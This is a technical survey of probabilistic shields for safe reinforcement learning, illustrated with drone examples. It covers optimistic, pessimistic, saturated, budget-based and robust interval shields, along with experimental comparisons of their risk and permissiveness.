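Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can guarantee both strong safety and strong permissiveness in every MDP, for any bound strictly between 0 and 1. Their counterexample has five states, which for the drone are the launch site, the left and right banks of a river, the destination and a crash. After launch, the wind carries the drone to the left or the right bank, each with probability 0.5. On either bank, a careful action takes it to the destination and a reckless action always ends in a crash. The bound is 0.5, which is far too high for a real drone but keeps the arithmetic simple.

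If the drone doesn't choose at random, it has four possible policies:

| Action on the left bank | Action on the right bank | Total risk | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0 | yes |
| reckless | careful | 0.5 | yes |
| careful | reckless | 0.5 | yes |
| reckless | reckless | 1 | no |

Suppose some shield guarantees both strong safety and strong permissiveness. When the drone lands on the left bank and chooses the reckless action, it may be following the policy in the second row, which is safe, so strong permissiveness requires the shield to allow the action. On the right bank, the drone may be following the policy in the third row, which is also safe, so the shield must allow the reckless action there too. But then the shield never corrects a drone that is reckless on both banks, and that drone always crashes. This violates strong safety, so no shield can guarantee both properties.

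The total risk depends on every branch the flight could have taken, but the shield observes only the branch the flight took. Whether the reckless action on the left bank is acceptable depends on what the drone would have done on the right bank, and even a complete history of the flight contains no information about that. Unlike a shield, a program that could inspect the agent's whole policy before launch could calculate the total risk and reject unsafe policies.

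The same argument works for smaller bounds. Suppose the bound is 0.1, and the wind carries the drone to each bank with probability 0.05, straight into a crash with probability 0.05, and otherwise to the destination. Being reckless on one bank gives a total risk of 0.1, which is within the bound, but being reckless on both gives 0.15, which exceeds it. A shield that never blocks a safe policy must again allow the reckless action on either bank.

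### Incurred risk and the optimistic shield

The shield can't observe what the agent would have done on other branches, so it has to rely on an assumption. In Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield, the assumption is that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on those branches and will do so from now on.

As before, m(s) is the minimal risk of state s, now counted over the rest of the flight. The risk r(s, c) of a choice c is the average risk of the actions it may select. The difference r(s, c) − m(s) is the extra risk of c compared with the safest choice.

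Some decisions arise on only a small share of flights, so their extra risk adds less to the total. Let p₀, p₁ and so on be the probabilities, calculated at launch, that the flight reaches each decision through exactly the history that occurred. These include the wind's probabilities and those of the agent's own random choices. If the states so far are s₀ to sₜ and the choices are c₀ to cₜ, including the one under consideration, the incurred risk is

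Σ pₖ · (r(sₖ, cₖ) − m(sₖ)), with k running from 0 to t.

The safest policy has a total risk of m(s₀). If the agent departs from it at one point, the total rises by the extra risk of that choice, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. So m(s₀) plus the incurred risk is the total risk of an agent that made the observed choices on this path and acts as safely as possible everywhere else. The optimistic shield allows a choice if this total is at most ν. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

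In an example from Heck and colleagues, a drone moves through a chain of three states, passing two blocks and then landing. Each block has a careful route and a shortcut with a crash risk of 0.1. The landing fails with probability 0.1 whatever the drone does, so the minimal risk is 0.1 in all three states. With a bound of 0.2, the drone may incur an extra risk of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

A shortcut at the first block, followed by careful flying, has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. This is 0.09 above the minimum and within the allowance of 0.1, so the shield permits it. A second shortcut at the next block would also have an extra risk of 0.09, but only 90% of flights get that far after the first shortcut, so it would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 to the incurred risk. That would bring the incurred risk to 0.171, above the allowance, so the shield makes the drone take the careful route and the total risk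 of the flight stays at 0.19. A per-action limit of 0.2 would have allowed both shortcuts, since each has a risk of 0.19 when the drone decides on it, and the total risk would have been 0.271.

The optimistic shield is strongly permissive, so it never intervenes when a policy is safe. The extra risk along one path is only part of the policy's total extra risk over all paths, and a safe policy's total is within the allowance.

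This shield's safety guarantee is weaker. At every point of a flight, the agent's choices so far agree with at least one safe policy, which acts as safely as possible everywhere else. The agent may not be following any such policy, however. Heck and colleagues call this guarantee weak safety, and compare the shield to a court that treats the policy as innocent until proven guilty.

### How the optimistic shield can fail

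In the river example, the minimal risk at launch is 0, so the allowance is the full 0.5. The drone reaches the left bank with probability 0.5, and the reckless action there has an extra risk of 1. The incurred risk is therefore 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which the shield allows. The calculation for the right bank is the same, so the shield allows the reckless action there too. But a drone that is reckless on both banks crashes on every flight, so its total risk is 1, twice the allowance.

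With more branches, the total risk can exceed the shield's bound by any factor. If the wind could carry the drone to 100 places with equal probability, a reckless action in one of them would add only 1% to the total risk. A shield with a bound of 1% would allow the action in all 100 places, and the drone would again crash on every flight. The shield effectively gives each branch the whole allowance, though the branches should share it.

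Random choices can cause the same problem even when the route itself has no branches. Suppose the drone with two blocks and a landing tosses a coin at the first block to decide whether to take the shortcut, and always takes the shortcut at the second. The coin toss adds a risk of 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045. If the drone takes the first shortcut and survives, the second adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.0405, which brings the sum to 0.0855. If the drone takes the careful route at the first block, the shortcut at the second adds 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, which brings the sum to 0.09. Both sums are below 0.1, so the shield never intervenes. The total risk is still 0.1 + 0.045 + 0.0405 + 0.045 = 0.2305, which is above the bound of 0.2. This case matters in practice because learning agents often choose at random to explore.

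### Incurred safety and the pessimistic shield

Heck and colleagues' pessimistic shield makes the opposite assumption, that the agent acts as dangerously as possible on all other branches and from now on. Write M(s) for the highest probability of reaching a bad state from s, over all ways of acting, and R(s, c) for the risk of making choice c and acting as dangerously as possible afterwards. The incurred safety of a flight measures how much its choices have reduced the risk compared with the most dangerous policy:

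Σ pₖ · (M(sₖ) − R(sₖ, cₖ)), with k again running from 0 to t.

Subtracting this sum from M(s₀) gives the total risk of an agent that made the observed choices on this path and acts as dangerously as possible everywhere else. The pessimistic shield allows a choice only if this worst-case risk is at most ν, so the incurred safety must be at least M(s₀) − ν. Until the incurred safety reaches that level, the shield restricts the agent to the safest actions. If the most dangerous policy meets the bound, the shield blocks nothing.

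On the route with two blocks and a landing, the most dangerous policy takes both shortcuts and has a risk of 0.271. The drone must therefore accumulate a safety of at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 before it may take a risk. A shortcut at the first block contributes nothing, so the shield replaces it with the careful route. This lowers the worst-case risk from 0.271 to 0.19, which contributes 0.081 and is enough to let the drone take the shortcut at the second block. The shield also blocks the coin toss at the first block because it would contribute only 0.0405. The worst-case total risk after the toss would be 0.2305, the same risk that the drone in the earlier example reaches under the optimistic shield.

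The table shows what the two shields do with each plan that involves no random choice. Each cell lists the actions at the first and second blocks.

| The drone's plan | Total risk of the plan | Under the optimistic shield | Under the pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful, careful | 0.1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| careful, shortcut | 0.19 | unchanged | unchanged |
| shortcut, careful | 0.19 | unchanged | careful, careful (0.1) |
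| shortcut, shortcut | 0.271 | shortcut, careful (0.19) | careful, shortcut (0.19) |

In the third row, the pessimistic shield blocks a safe plan because a drone that chooses the first shortcut might also choose the second.

The pessimistic shield is strongly safe. If the incurred safety never reaches the required level, the agent takes only the safest actions, and its total risk is m(s₀). If the incurred safety reaches that level on some path, the agent's total risk stays within the bound even if it takes the riskiest actions on every other path. The calculation for one path therefore accounts for every branch, unlike the optimistic shield's calculation.

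The drawback is that the shield is only weakly permissive. Whenever it blocks a choice, at least one unsafe policy would have made the same choices up to and including that one. The agent's actual policy may still be safe, so Heck and colleagues describe the shield as treating the policy as guilty until proven innocent.

With a bound of 0, both shields behave like a classical shield, and with any other bound the optimistic shield permits every policy that the pessimistic one does. Neither needs much computation during a flight, because once a model checker has calculated the minimal or maximal risks, the shield only has to update the probability of the current path and a running sum. A learning agent should be able to observe both numbers, as it should any memory that a shield keeps.

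### What the weak guarantees still rule out

A limit on each action can fail to provide even the weak guarantees. On the route with four blocks, a limit of 0.1 allows the drone to take a second shortcut. The total risk is then at least 0.19, however carefully the drone flies afterwards, so no safe policy would make the same choices.

Heck and colleagues prove that the multiplicative limit can violate both weak safety and weak permissiveness. Suppose the bound is 0.2, and the drone makes a single decision between a risk of 0.2 and one of 0.3. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the riskier action because 0.5 × 0.3 is less than the lower risk of 0.2, but a drone that always takes that action has a total risk of 0.3, which exceeds the bound. If the two risks are 0 and 0.2, every policy is safe, but the shield blocks the action with a risk of 0.2 because 0.5 × 0.2 is greater than 0.

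One advantage of per-action limits is that they protect the agent even in unlikely situations. In the river example, a limit of 0.5 blocks the reckless action on both banks because it is certain to cause a crash. The optimistic shield allows the action on a bank that the drone had only an even chance of reaching. More generally, a bound on the total risk lets an agent act disastrously in any situation that is rare enough. A designer who considers this unacceptable would need both kinds of limit.

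The pessimistic shield also blocks the reckless action on both banks, but for a different reason. On either bank, it assumes that the drone would have crashed on the other, which uses up the whole bound of 0.5. As a result, the drone never crashes, although the designer would have accepted a crash on half of all flights. A shield could safely allow the reckless action on one bank, as long as it always blocked that action on the other.

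## Shields that keep the total risk below a bound

A shield can guarantee a bound on the total risk if it divides the permitted risk among the branches of a flight in advance. It then doesn't matter what the drone would have done on the other bank of the river, because the division already limits the risk there. Heck and colleagues use a program to derive the division from records of the agent's behaviour, while Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have the agent learn the division that brings the most reward.

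### Dividing the risk between branches

In the river example, the wind carries the drone to each bank with probability 0.5, the reckless action always ends in a crash, and the bound on the total risk is 0.5. Suppose the shield lets the drone be reckless with probability at most p on the left bank and at most 1 − p on the right. The total risk is then at most 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5, whatever the drone does. With p = 1, the drone may be reckless on the left bank only. With p = 0.5, it may be reckless with probability at most 0.5 on each bank.

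None of these shields can allow more recklessness without letting the total risk exceed the bound. If the shield with p = 0.5 also let the drone be reckless with probability 0.6 on the left bank, the total risk could reach 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. Heck and colleagues call a strongly safe shield saturated if allowing any additional policy would make it no longer strongly safe.

Saturation is weaker than strong permissiveness. The shield with p = 1 blocks a policy that flies the drone carefully on the left bank and recklessly on the right, although this policy is safe. The shield with p = 0 allows that policy but blocks the reverse. Both shields are saturated, and the better choice depends on which bank is the one where reckless flying earns more reward.

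Every saturated shield allows at least as much as the pessimistic shield. The optimistic shield allows a choice whenever some saturated shield would, so it combines permissions from different divisions of the risk, and the total risk can exceed the bound.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP in which some policy meets the bound, but their general proof doesn't show how to find one. If the MDP has no cycles, listing every possible path and then solving a linear program yields such a shield. The number of paths usually grows exponentially with their length, so this works only for small problems.

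### Building a shield from recorded flights

Heck and colleagues instead build a shield gradually. They start with one that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of the agent's behaviour. Each entry in the log consists of a history and the choice the agent made after it. For each entry, the program does the following:

1. It allows the choice after that exact history, along with the earlier choices that led there.
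2. It calculates the total risk of the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield allows.
3. It keeps the addition if this risk is within the bound ν, and otherwise discards it.

The second step works backwards from the longest histories to compute V(h), the highest risk that the shield permits after a history h ending in state s. If the shield has no recorded choices for h, it allows only the safest actions, so V(h) = m(s). Otherwise, V(h) is the largest of m(s) and the risks of the allowed choices. The risk of a choice is the average of V over the histories that could follow it. V at launch is the total risk of the worst allowed policy.

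In the river example, the total risk is 0 at the start. Allowing the reckless action on the left bank raises it to 0.5, so the program keeps the addition. Allowing it on the right bank as well would raise the total to 1, so the program discards that entry. If the log had listed the right bank first, the program would have allowed the reckless action there instead.

A shield built this way can also use its memory of earlier decisions. In the example with two blocks and a landing, each shortcut has a crash risk of 0.1, the landing fails with probability 0.1, and the bound is 0.2. A single shortcut at either block gives a total risk of 0.19, so the program accepts it. The program rejects a second shortcut, which would raise the total risk to 0.271. The resulting shield allows a shortcut at either block but not at both, whereas the pessimistic shield allows one only at the second block.

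Now suppose the drone tosses a coin to decide whether to take the first shortcut, and always wants to take the second. The optimistic shield let this drone reach a total risk of 0.2305. The gradual construction allows the second shortcut after only one outcome of the toss:

- If the log first lists a flight that was careful at the first block, allowing the second shortcut there gives a total risk of 0.19. Allowing it after the other outcome would bring the total to 0.2305, so the program rejects it.
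- If the log first lists a flight that took the first shortcut, allowing the second gives a total risk of 0.1855. The program then has to reject the shortcut for the drone that was careful.

The order of the log therefore matters. A useless early choice can use up allowed risk that a better choice needs later. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early entries through another shield.

A choice that takes the shortcut with probability 0.4 differs from one that takes it with probability 0.5, so a log can't contain every choice an agent might make. The shield can also allow any mixture of choices that it already allows after the same history, since a mixture is never riskier than its riskiest component. The shield checks whether a choice is such a mixture by solving a small linear program.

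The finished shield makes the same decision as some saturated shield on every entry in the log. As the log grows, the finished shield approaches a saturated shield, though it may not reach one in finite time.

### Updating the shield between flights

An offline shield is built from a log collected beforehand. An online shield starts without a log and allows only the safest actions on the first flight. After each flight, the program expands the shield to allow choices that the agent proposed, as long as the total risk of the worst allowed policy stays within the bound. The shield therefore blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, but may allow it from the next flight onwards.

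This is safe because the shield doesn't change during a flight. Whatever happened on earlier flights, the current shield allows no policy with a total risk above ν.

A shield updated at every step could allow acceptable choices immediately, but Heck and colleagues prove that this breaks the guarantee. Suppose a drone that is reckless on both banks makes its first flight. If it lands on the left bank, the program calculates a total risk of 0.5 for the reckless action there and allows it. If it lands on the right bank, the program does the same for that bank, with the left bank still restricted to the careful action. The drone crashes in both cases. Each updated shield is safe on its own, but which one applies depends on the wind, so each branch can use the whole risk allowance, as with the optimistic shield.

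### Memoryless shields

A shield that records full histories treats two flights separately if they reach the same cell by different routes. A memoryless shield uses only the current state and the proposed choice. One entry in its log applies to every flight through that state, so the shield needs fewer entries and usually less storage. Checking each addition can take longer because the program has to run a model checker on the MDP.

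Memoryless shields closely resemble permissive policies and, like them, can allow the shortcut at only one of the two blocks. Finding the least restrictive permissive policy is NP-hard, and the construction avoids that search by accepting choices in the order they appear in the log.

### How much the constructed shields allow

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on the slippery corridor, the power management task and the two drone delivery tasks, whose models range from 15 to about 87,000 states. In each task they tested an agent trained purely for reward, a cautious agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. They tested each agent with three bounds, 5%, 10% and 20% in the corridor and 1%, 5% and 20% elsewhere, for a total of 36 cases. Episodes lasted 50 steps, and they built each offline shield from a million steps of the same agent's behaviour.

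The table shows nine of the cases. Each pair of numbers gives the risk of reaching a bad state and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed, both in percent.

| Task and agent | Risk without a shield | Bound | Classical | Additive | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, reward only | 12.5 | 10 | 0 / 2.0 | 0 / 2.0 | 10.0 / 20.4 | 10.0 / 20.2 | 0 / 2.0 |
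| Power management, reward only | 47.9 | 5 | 0 / 77.1 | 47.9 / 100 | 4.7 / 83.9 | 5.0 / 84.8 | 4.4 / 84.4 |
| Power management, random | 13.1 | 5 | 0 / 79.8 | 13.1 / 100 | 0.5 / 83.1 | 0.6 / 84.1 | 3.7 / 98.9 |
| Smaller drone task, reward only | 24.0 | 20 | 0 / 20.7 | 24.0 / 100 | 16.0 / 53.8 | 20.0 / 65.6 | 5.4 / 23.9 |
| Smaller drone task, cautious | 1.4 | 20 | 0 / 55.4 | 1.4 / 100 | 0.9 / 81.0 | 1.1 / 85.5 | 0.1 / 64.0 |
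| Smaller drone task, random | 96.2 | 5 | 0 / 72.2 | 5.2 / 83.9 | 0 / 72.3 | 0 / 72.2 | 0.6 / 74.9 |
| Larger drone task, reward only | 91.2 | 5 | 0 / 16.0 | 0 / 16.0 | 5.0 / 24.7 | 5.0 / 25.6 | 0 / 16.0 |
| Larger drone task, reward only | 91.2 | 20 | 0 / 16.0 | 13.9 / 91.5 | 19.7 / 73.3 | 20.0 / 74.3 | 0 / 16.0 |
| Larger drone task, random | 100 | 5 | 0 / 76.2 | 10.1 / 76.4 | 4.2 / 76.4 | 5.0 / 76.5 | 0 / 76.2 |

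The additive shield exceeded the bound in 12 of the 36 cases, seven of them in the power management task. The online, offline and memoryless shields never exceeded it, and in most cases one of these three was the most permissive shield that met the bound. They sometimes allowed far more choices than the classical shield. In the corridor with a 10% bound, the online and offline shields allowed the reward-driven agent about ten times as many choices as the classical shield did.

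In three cases, all with a 20% bound, the additive shield met the bound and was still clearly more permissive than the safe shields. These were the smaller drone task with the cautious and random agents, and the larger one with the reward-driven agent. A designer can't rely on this, because the additive rule doesn't calculate the total risk. Model checking could confirm that a particular finished agent stays within the bound, but the result wouldn't apply to another agent.

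The safe shields often blocked choices for lack of data. In the smaller drone task, the cautious agent had a risk of 1.4% without a shield, well below the 20% bound, yet the offline shield blocked 14.5% of its choices. With the random agent, the offline shield was no more permissive than the classical one, probably because this agent rarely repeats a history.

The online shield was usually almost as permissive as the offline shield, so collecting a log beforehand seems to help little. Memoryless shields varied more in permissiveness. They allowed nearly everything the random agent did in the power management task with a 5% bound, but in all nine cases of the larger drone task they allowed no more than the classical shield.

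The pessimistic shield's permissiveness was within half a percentage point of the classical shield's in every case. With the optimistic shield, the random agent crashed on 78.5% of its flights in the larger drone task, although the bound was 1%.

### Data, speed and memory

Most offline shields came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 recorded steps, or 800 episodes. Only the shield for the reward-driven agent in the smaller drone task needed more. Recording 40,000 steps is manageable in a simulator but could be a lot for a real drone.

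The next table gives the range over the four tasks for the reward-driven agent with a 20% bound. The speeds include the time to simulate the environment on a single processor core.

| Shield | Queries per second | Additional memory |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 2,200–2,900 | 1–11 MB |
| Additive | 2,200–3,000 | 1–14 MB |
| Online | 700–1,800 | 72–432 MB |
| Offline | 1,600–2,300 | 40–391 MB |
| Memoryless | 1,200–2,500 | 27–194 MB |

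Memory use depends more on the variety of recorded behaviour than on the size of the model. The online shield needed 432 MB in the smaller drone task and only 99 MB in the larger one. In the power management task, the offline shield needed 391 MB, and dropping the history reduced this to 27 MB.

Longer episodes slow the online shield because it has longer histories to check. In the smaller drone task, its speed fell from 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes. Even at the lower speed, each query takes under four milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle in tasks of this size.

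### Learning under a shield with a memory

None of the three agents learned during these tests, so the results don't show how well an agent would learn under a constructed shield. Learning could be difficult because an online shield changes after every episode, a case the convergence proof for shielded learning doesn't cover. The construction also never withdraws a permission, so choices from early exploration may use up risk that the agent would later prefer to take elsewhere.

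The agent should also be able to observe the shield's memory, which here is the full history. Histories are long and rarely repeat, so they are hard to learn from.

### A risk budget that the agent divides

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues summarise the history in one number, a budget q that they add to each state. It is the highest permitted probability of reaching a bad state from that point on, and it starts equal to the bound on the total risk.

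At each step, the agent chooses a probability x(a) for each action a and a budget q(s′) for every state s′ that might come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

- The average of the next budgets must not exceed the current one: Σ x(a) · P(s, a, s′) · q(s′) ≤ q, where the sum runs over all actions a and next states s′.
- No state may receive a budget below its minimal risk, so q(s′) ≥ m(s′). A bad state therefore always has a budget of 1.

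In the river example, the drone starts with a budget of q = 0.5. It can divide this into a budget of p for the left bank and 1 − p for the right, since their average is 0.5. It may then be reckless on each bank with a probability up to that bank's budget. These are the same divisions as in the saturated shields, but here the agent can learn from its rewards which one is best.

On the route with two blocks and a landing, the drone starts with a risk budget of q = 0.2. If it takes the first shortcut, it crashes with probability 0.1 and otherwise reaches the second block with budget q′. The first condition requires 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q′ ≤ 0.2, so q′ is at most about 0.111. Taking the second shortcut and then landing has a risk of 0.19, which exceeds this budget if the drone always does it. The drone may still take the second shortcut with a probability of about 0.12, which uses up the remaining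 budget and brings the total risk to 0.2. If the drone is careful at the first block, it keeps the full budget of 0.2 and may always take the second shortcut.

The budget applies to expected risk, so it is less restrictive than a limit on the total cost of each run. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example in which the expected cost must not exceed 0.5, and the best permitted policy takes a costly action half the time. A classical shield would forbid this action. A per-run limit of 0.5 would also forbid it, because a single run with the action costs more than that.

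### Why the bound holds

The proof of safety is by induction on the number of steps. Over zero steps, an agent that is not already in a bad state has a crash probability of 0, which is within any budget. Suppose the crash probability over n steps from every state is within that state's budget. Then the crash probability over n + 1 steps is at most the average of the next budgets, which the first condition keeps within the current budget. The bound therefore holds over any number of steps, for every policy that depends only on the current state and budget.

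The agent also never gets stuck, because it can always take the safest action and assign each next state a risk budget equal to that state's minimal risk.

The shield needs the minimal risks, or upper bounds on them. Ordinary value iteration approaches these risks from below, so stopping it early would underestimate them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also calculates an upper bound. They assume a finite MDP in which the probabilities that matter for safety are known and at least one policy meets the bound on total risk.

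With exact minimal risks, the best policy on the enlarged states achieves as much reward as the best safe policy of the original MDP, even if that policy uses the whole history. With upper bounds on these risks, the reward approaches this optimum as the bounds become tighter, provided that some policy has a total risk strictly below the limit.

Any safe policy meets both conditions if each budget equals the policy's own risk from that point on. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns shields that observe only the history and the next choice. Here the agent also provides budgets for the branches that the flight doesn't take.

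For the same reason, the method can't simply be attached to a finished policy that outputs only actions, as Heck and colleagues' shields can. The agent must learn to set budgets, and its states and choices become more complex, which may slow learning.

### Experiments with the risk budget

A neural network may output budgets and actions that break the rules. The agent therefore selects two actions along with the budgets. If the first action fits the current budget, the program executes it. If only the second fits, the program mixes the two and gives the first as much probability as the budget permits. If neither fits, the program uses a weighted average of permitted mixtures. According to the software's documentation, *Probabilistic Shielding*, the program adds the current budget to the agent's observations, so a standard learning algorithm can take it into account.

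Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combined the shield with proximal policy optimization and tested it in six environments:

- In media streaming, the agent keeps a data buffer from running empty. It may use the fast transmission mode on more than half of the steps in at most 0.1% of episodes.
- In two grid worlds with bombs, the agent looks for coloured zones that give a reward, while one move in ten goes in a random other direction. The bound is 5%.
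- In two grid worlds with lava, the agent has to reach the other side over a bridge or by going around, with a bound of 1%.
- In a version of PAC-MAN with one ghost, the agent collects coins, also with a bound of 1%. The safety model has over 100,000 states even without the coins.

The shielded agent stayed within the bound throughout training in all six environments. In the four grid worlds, its reward reached or came close to the maximum of 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent. It learned much more slowly in the lava worlds, where the unshielded agent immediately learned to take the direct path despite the danger.

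A bound of 5% per episode still permits an average of 50 accidents in 1,000 training episodes. A designer who trains on real equipment may therefore need a much lower bound than one who trains in simulation.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also tested two algorithms that learn to respect a safety limit without a shield. PPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty for unsafe behaviour, and constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each update of the policy. Both appeared to learn to respect the limit, but neither maximised the reward in any environment. With the bound relaxed to 50%, CPO found the best policy in media streaming and the smaller bomb world, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian still failed to find it in either.

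This comparison favors the shield, because it received the exact probabilities that matter for safety, while the other algorithms had to learn from experience. It shows how useful those probabilities are when they are available, but not which method would work better without them.

### Requirements on the remaining risk

In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026) extend the budget method to requirements that limit how often an agent gets into dangerous situations. One requirement is that, with at least 90% probability, the agent never enters a situation from which its chance of staying safe forever is below 60%. A designer might want a human to take over in such a situation.

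The enlarged state contains a separate number for each probability in the requirement, and the shield checks that the agent's choices keep all of them consistent. The guarantee again covers training as well as the final policy. The tests used media streaming, a bomb world and two sizes of PAC-MAN. As with the simpler budget, the shield requires the probabilities in advance.

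## Probabilistic shields when the probabilities must be learned

The guarantees described so far hold only within the shield's model, as Heck and colleagues state. In the grid example the wind probabilities were exact, but in practice a designer has to estimate them from test flights, old records or a simulator. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls obtaining a reliable model an open problem.

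### What errors in the model do

The grid example assumes that a gust pushes the drone off course with probability 0.05. With a risk limit of 0.05, the shield lets the drone fly east from 3B because the calculated risk is 0.0475. If the true gust probability is 0.2, the true risk is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, more than three times the limit.

If the true probability is only 0.01, the error reduces performance. Flying north from 4A has a calculated risk of 0.0975, so the shield allows no action there, although the true risk is 0.0199. An overestimate can be worse under a bound on the total risk. If it pushes the minimal risk at launch above the bound, no policy appears safe and the designer can't build a shield.

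*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the model's error in the outcome probabilities is at most η at each step, the risk over T steps can be off by up to Tη. An error of 0.01 per step could therefore change the risk over 20 steps by as much as 0.2.

If the model omits a danger, its calculated risk is zero, so even the strictest risk limit doesn't stop the agent from running into it. Classical shields have the same limitation. Some dangers lie outside what such models describe. For example, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Wrong assumptions can harm the task as well as safety. According to *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the shield may then block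 useful behaviour or no longer ensure that the agent eventually does what it should.

### Intervals instead of single estimates

The obvious estimate of a probability is the observed frequency, so an action that failed in 2 of 100 trials has an estimated failure probability of 0.02. With few trials, this estimate can be far from the truth. An action that fails with probability 0.1 has a 35% chance of never failing in ten trials, and a shield that used the frequency would then assign it no risk.

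The main remedy is to replace each estimate with an interval that very probably contains the true value. By Hoeffding's inequality, after n trials the true probability lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the observed frequency, with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. Halving this margin therefore takes four times as many trials. For 100 trials and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.136, so an action with an observed failure rate of 0.02 could have a failure probability as high as 0.156. A shield with a limit of 0.05 would block it. Lowering the upper end of the interval to 0.05 at the same failure rate requires a margin of 0.03, which takes about 2,050 trials.

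The guarantee requires every interval in the model to contain the true transition probability. The usual method divides the permitted probability of error, δ, among the intervals. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 uncertain transitions, each interval needs a confidence of 99.995%, and estimating each probability to within 0.03 then takes about 5,900 trials per action.

Hoeffding's margin is as wide for rare events as for common ones, so it is wider than necessary for accidents. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution and is narrower for rare events. Its upper end is 0.07 for 2 failures in 100 trials and below 0.05 for 5 failures in 250 trials.

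### The robust recursion

An interval MDP is an MDP with an interval in place of each probability. Its shield uses the worst probabilities that fit the intervals. Write m̄ and r̄ for the worst-case versions of the minimal risk m and the action risk r. As before, m̄(s, h) = 1 in bad states and m̄(s, 0) = 0 in all others. The other two rules become:

- r̄(s, a, h) = max Σ P(s′) · m̄(s′, h − 1), where the maximum runs over all probabilities P(s′) that lie within their intervals and add up to 1.
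- m̄(s, h) is the smallest r̄(s, a, h) over the available actions a.

To find the maximum, a program can give every next state its lowest possible probability. It then distributes the remaining probability in order of risk, starting with the riskiest state and raising each state's probability as far as its upper limit allows. As with a classical shield, the calculation is a game against an opponent, but this opponent can choose only probabilities within the intervals.

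Suppose the designer tested each action 100 times in each cell of the drone's grid, and each set of 100 trials had two gusts. The table gives the resulting risks over three steps, and the risks if each set instead had 2,050 trials and 41 gusts. Each interval has 95% confidence on its own.

| Cell and action | Risk from frequencies | Worst-case risk, 100 trials | Worst-case risk, 2,050 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
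| 3A, north | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.0025 |
| 3B, east | 0.0196 | 0.156 | 0.05 |
| 4B, north | 0.02 | 0.156 | 0.05 |
| 4A, north | 0.0396 | 0.287 | 0.0975 |

With a limit of 0.05, a shield that used the frequencies would allow all four actions. A shield that uses the intervals allows only the first action after 100 trials, and all but the last after 2,050.

Flying east from 3B shows why the calculation needs both ends of each interval. A gust in 3B pushes the drone north to 4C, out of danger, so the worst case is no gust in 3B followed by the highest possible chance of a gust in 4B. Assuming strong wind everywhere, with a gust probability of 0.156, would have given 0.132, which is too low.

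If every interval contains the true probability, the worst-case risk is at least the true minimal risk. A limit on the worst-case risk therefore holds in the real environment with the same confidence as the intervals.

### Outcomes that nobody has seen

Intervals can't rule out dangers that haven't been observed, because no number of safe trials can show that an unseen outcome is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe a common workaround of assuming a minimum probability for every outcome that can occur. If that minimum is 0.05, any particular possible outcome has at least a 95% chance of appearing within 59 trials. If it is 0.001, reaching the same chance takes about 3,000 trials. The data can't confirm the assumed minimum.

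Another option is to assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible and has to learn only their probabilities. This is often realistic, since listing where the wind could carry a drone is easier than estimating how often it will. But any transition missing from the list keeps a probability of zero in the model.

### Learning the model from existing records

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen make this second assumption in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Offline reinforcement learning computes a policy entirely from existing records and is meant for settings where new trials would be costly or dangerous. The shield uses the same records and a list of unsafe states and target states.

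The program estimates each transition probability by counting the recorded transitions and adding a few imaginary observations of every possible outcome. It then puts a Hoeffding margin around each estimate, dividing a total error probability of 0.1 among all transitions. For each action, the model checker Storm calculates the worst-case probability that the agent enters an unsafe state before reaching a target, or never reaches one. The shield blocks actions for which this probability exceeds a limit.

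With at least 90% confidence, every action the shield allows meets the limit under the true probabilities, provided the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The theorem assumes that every state has an action within the limit, so it doesn't cover states where the shield uses its fallback. Hoeffding's inequality strictly applies only to plain frequencies, so the smoothing weakens the argument when there are few records. The shield limits the risk of each action, not the total risk.

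Galesloot and colleagues combined the shield with an algorithm that improves on the policy that produced the data. Where an action is rare in the data, the algorithm keeps the old policy's behaviour, which is safe only if the old policy was safe. The shield removes this dependence by taking the probability that the old policy gave to blocked actions and dividing it equally among the allowed ones.

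The experiments used randomly generated MDPs, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes and a version of PAC-MAN with about 118,000 states. The limit was 1% in PAC-MAN and 20% elsewhere. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 runs, and the reported results include the average performance and that of the worst ten runs.

The shield helped most when data were scarce. In PAC-MAN, the worst ten runs with a shield performed better than the average run without one, whatever the size of the dataset. On the frozen lake, policies learned from small datasets did not reach the goal with or without a shield, but the shielded ones avoided the holes while the unshielded ones took unsafe actions. With enough data, shielded and unshielded policies performed about equally well.

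More data sometimes made the old policy perform worse under the shield. With few records, the intervals were wide, so the shield was much stricter than its nominal 20% limit. As the intervals narrowed, the shield allowed actions whose true risk was close to 20%, and the old policy took them. A designer who picks a limit that works well on a small dataset may therefore need to lower it as records accumulate.

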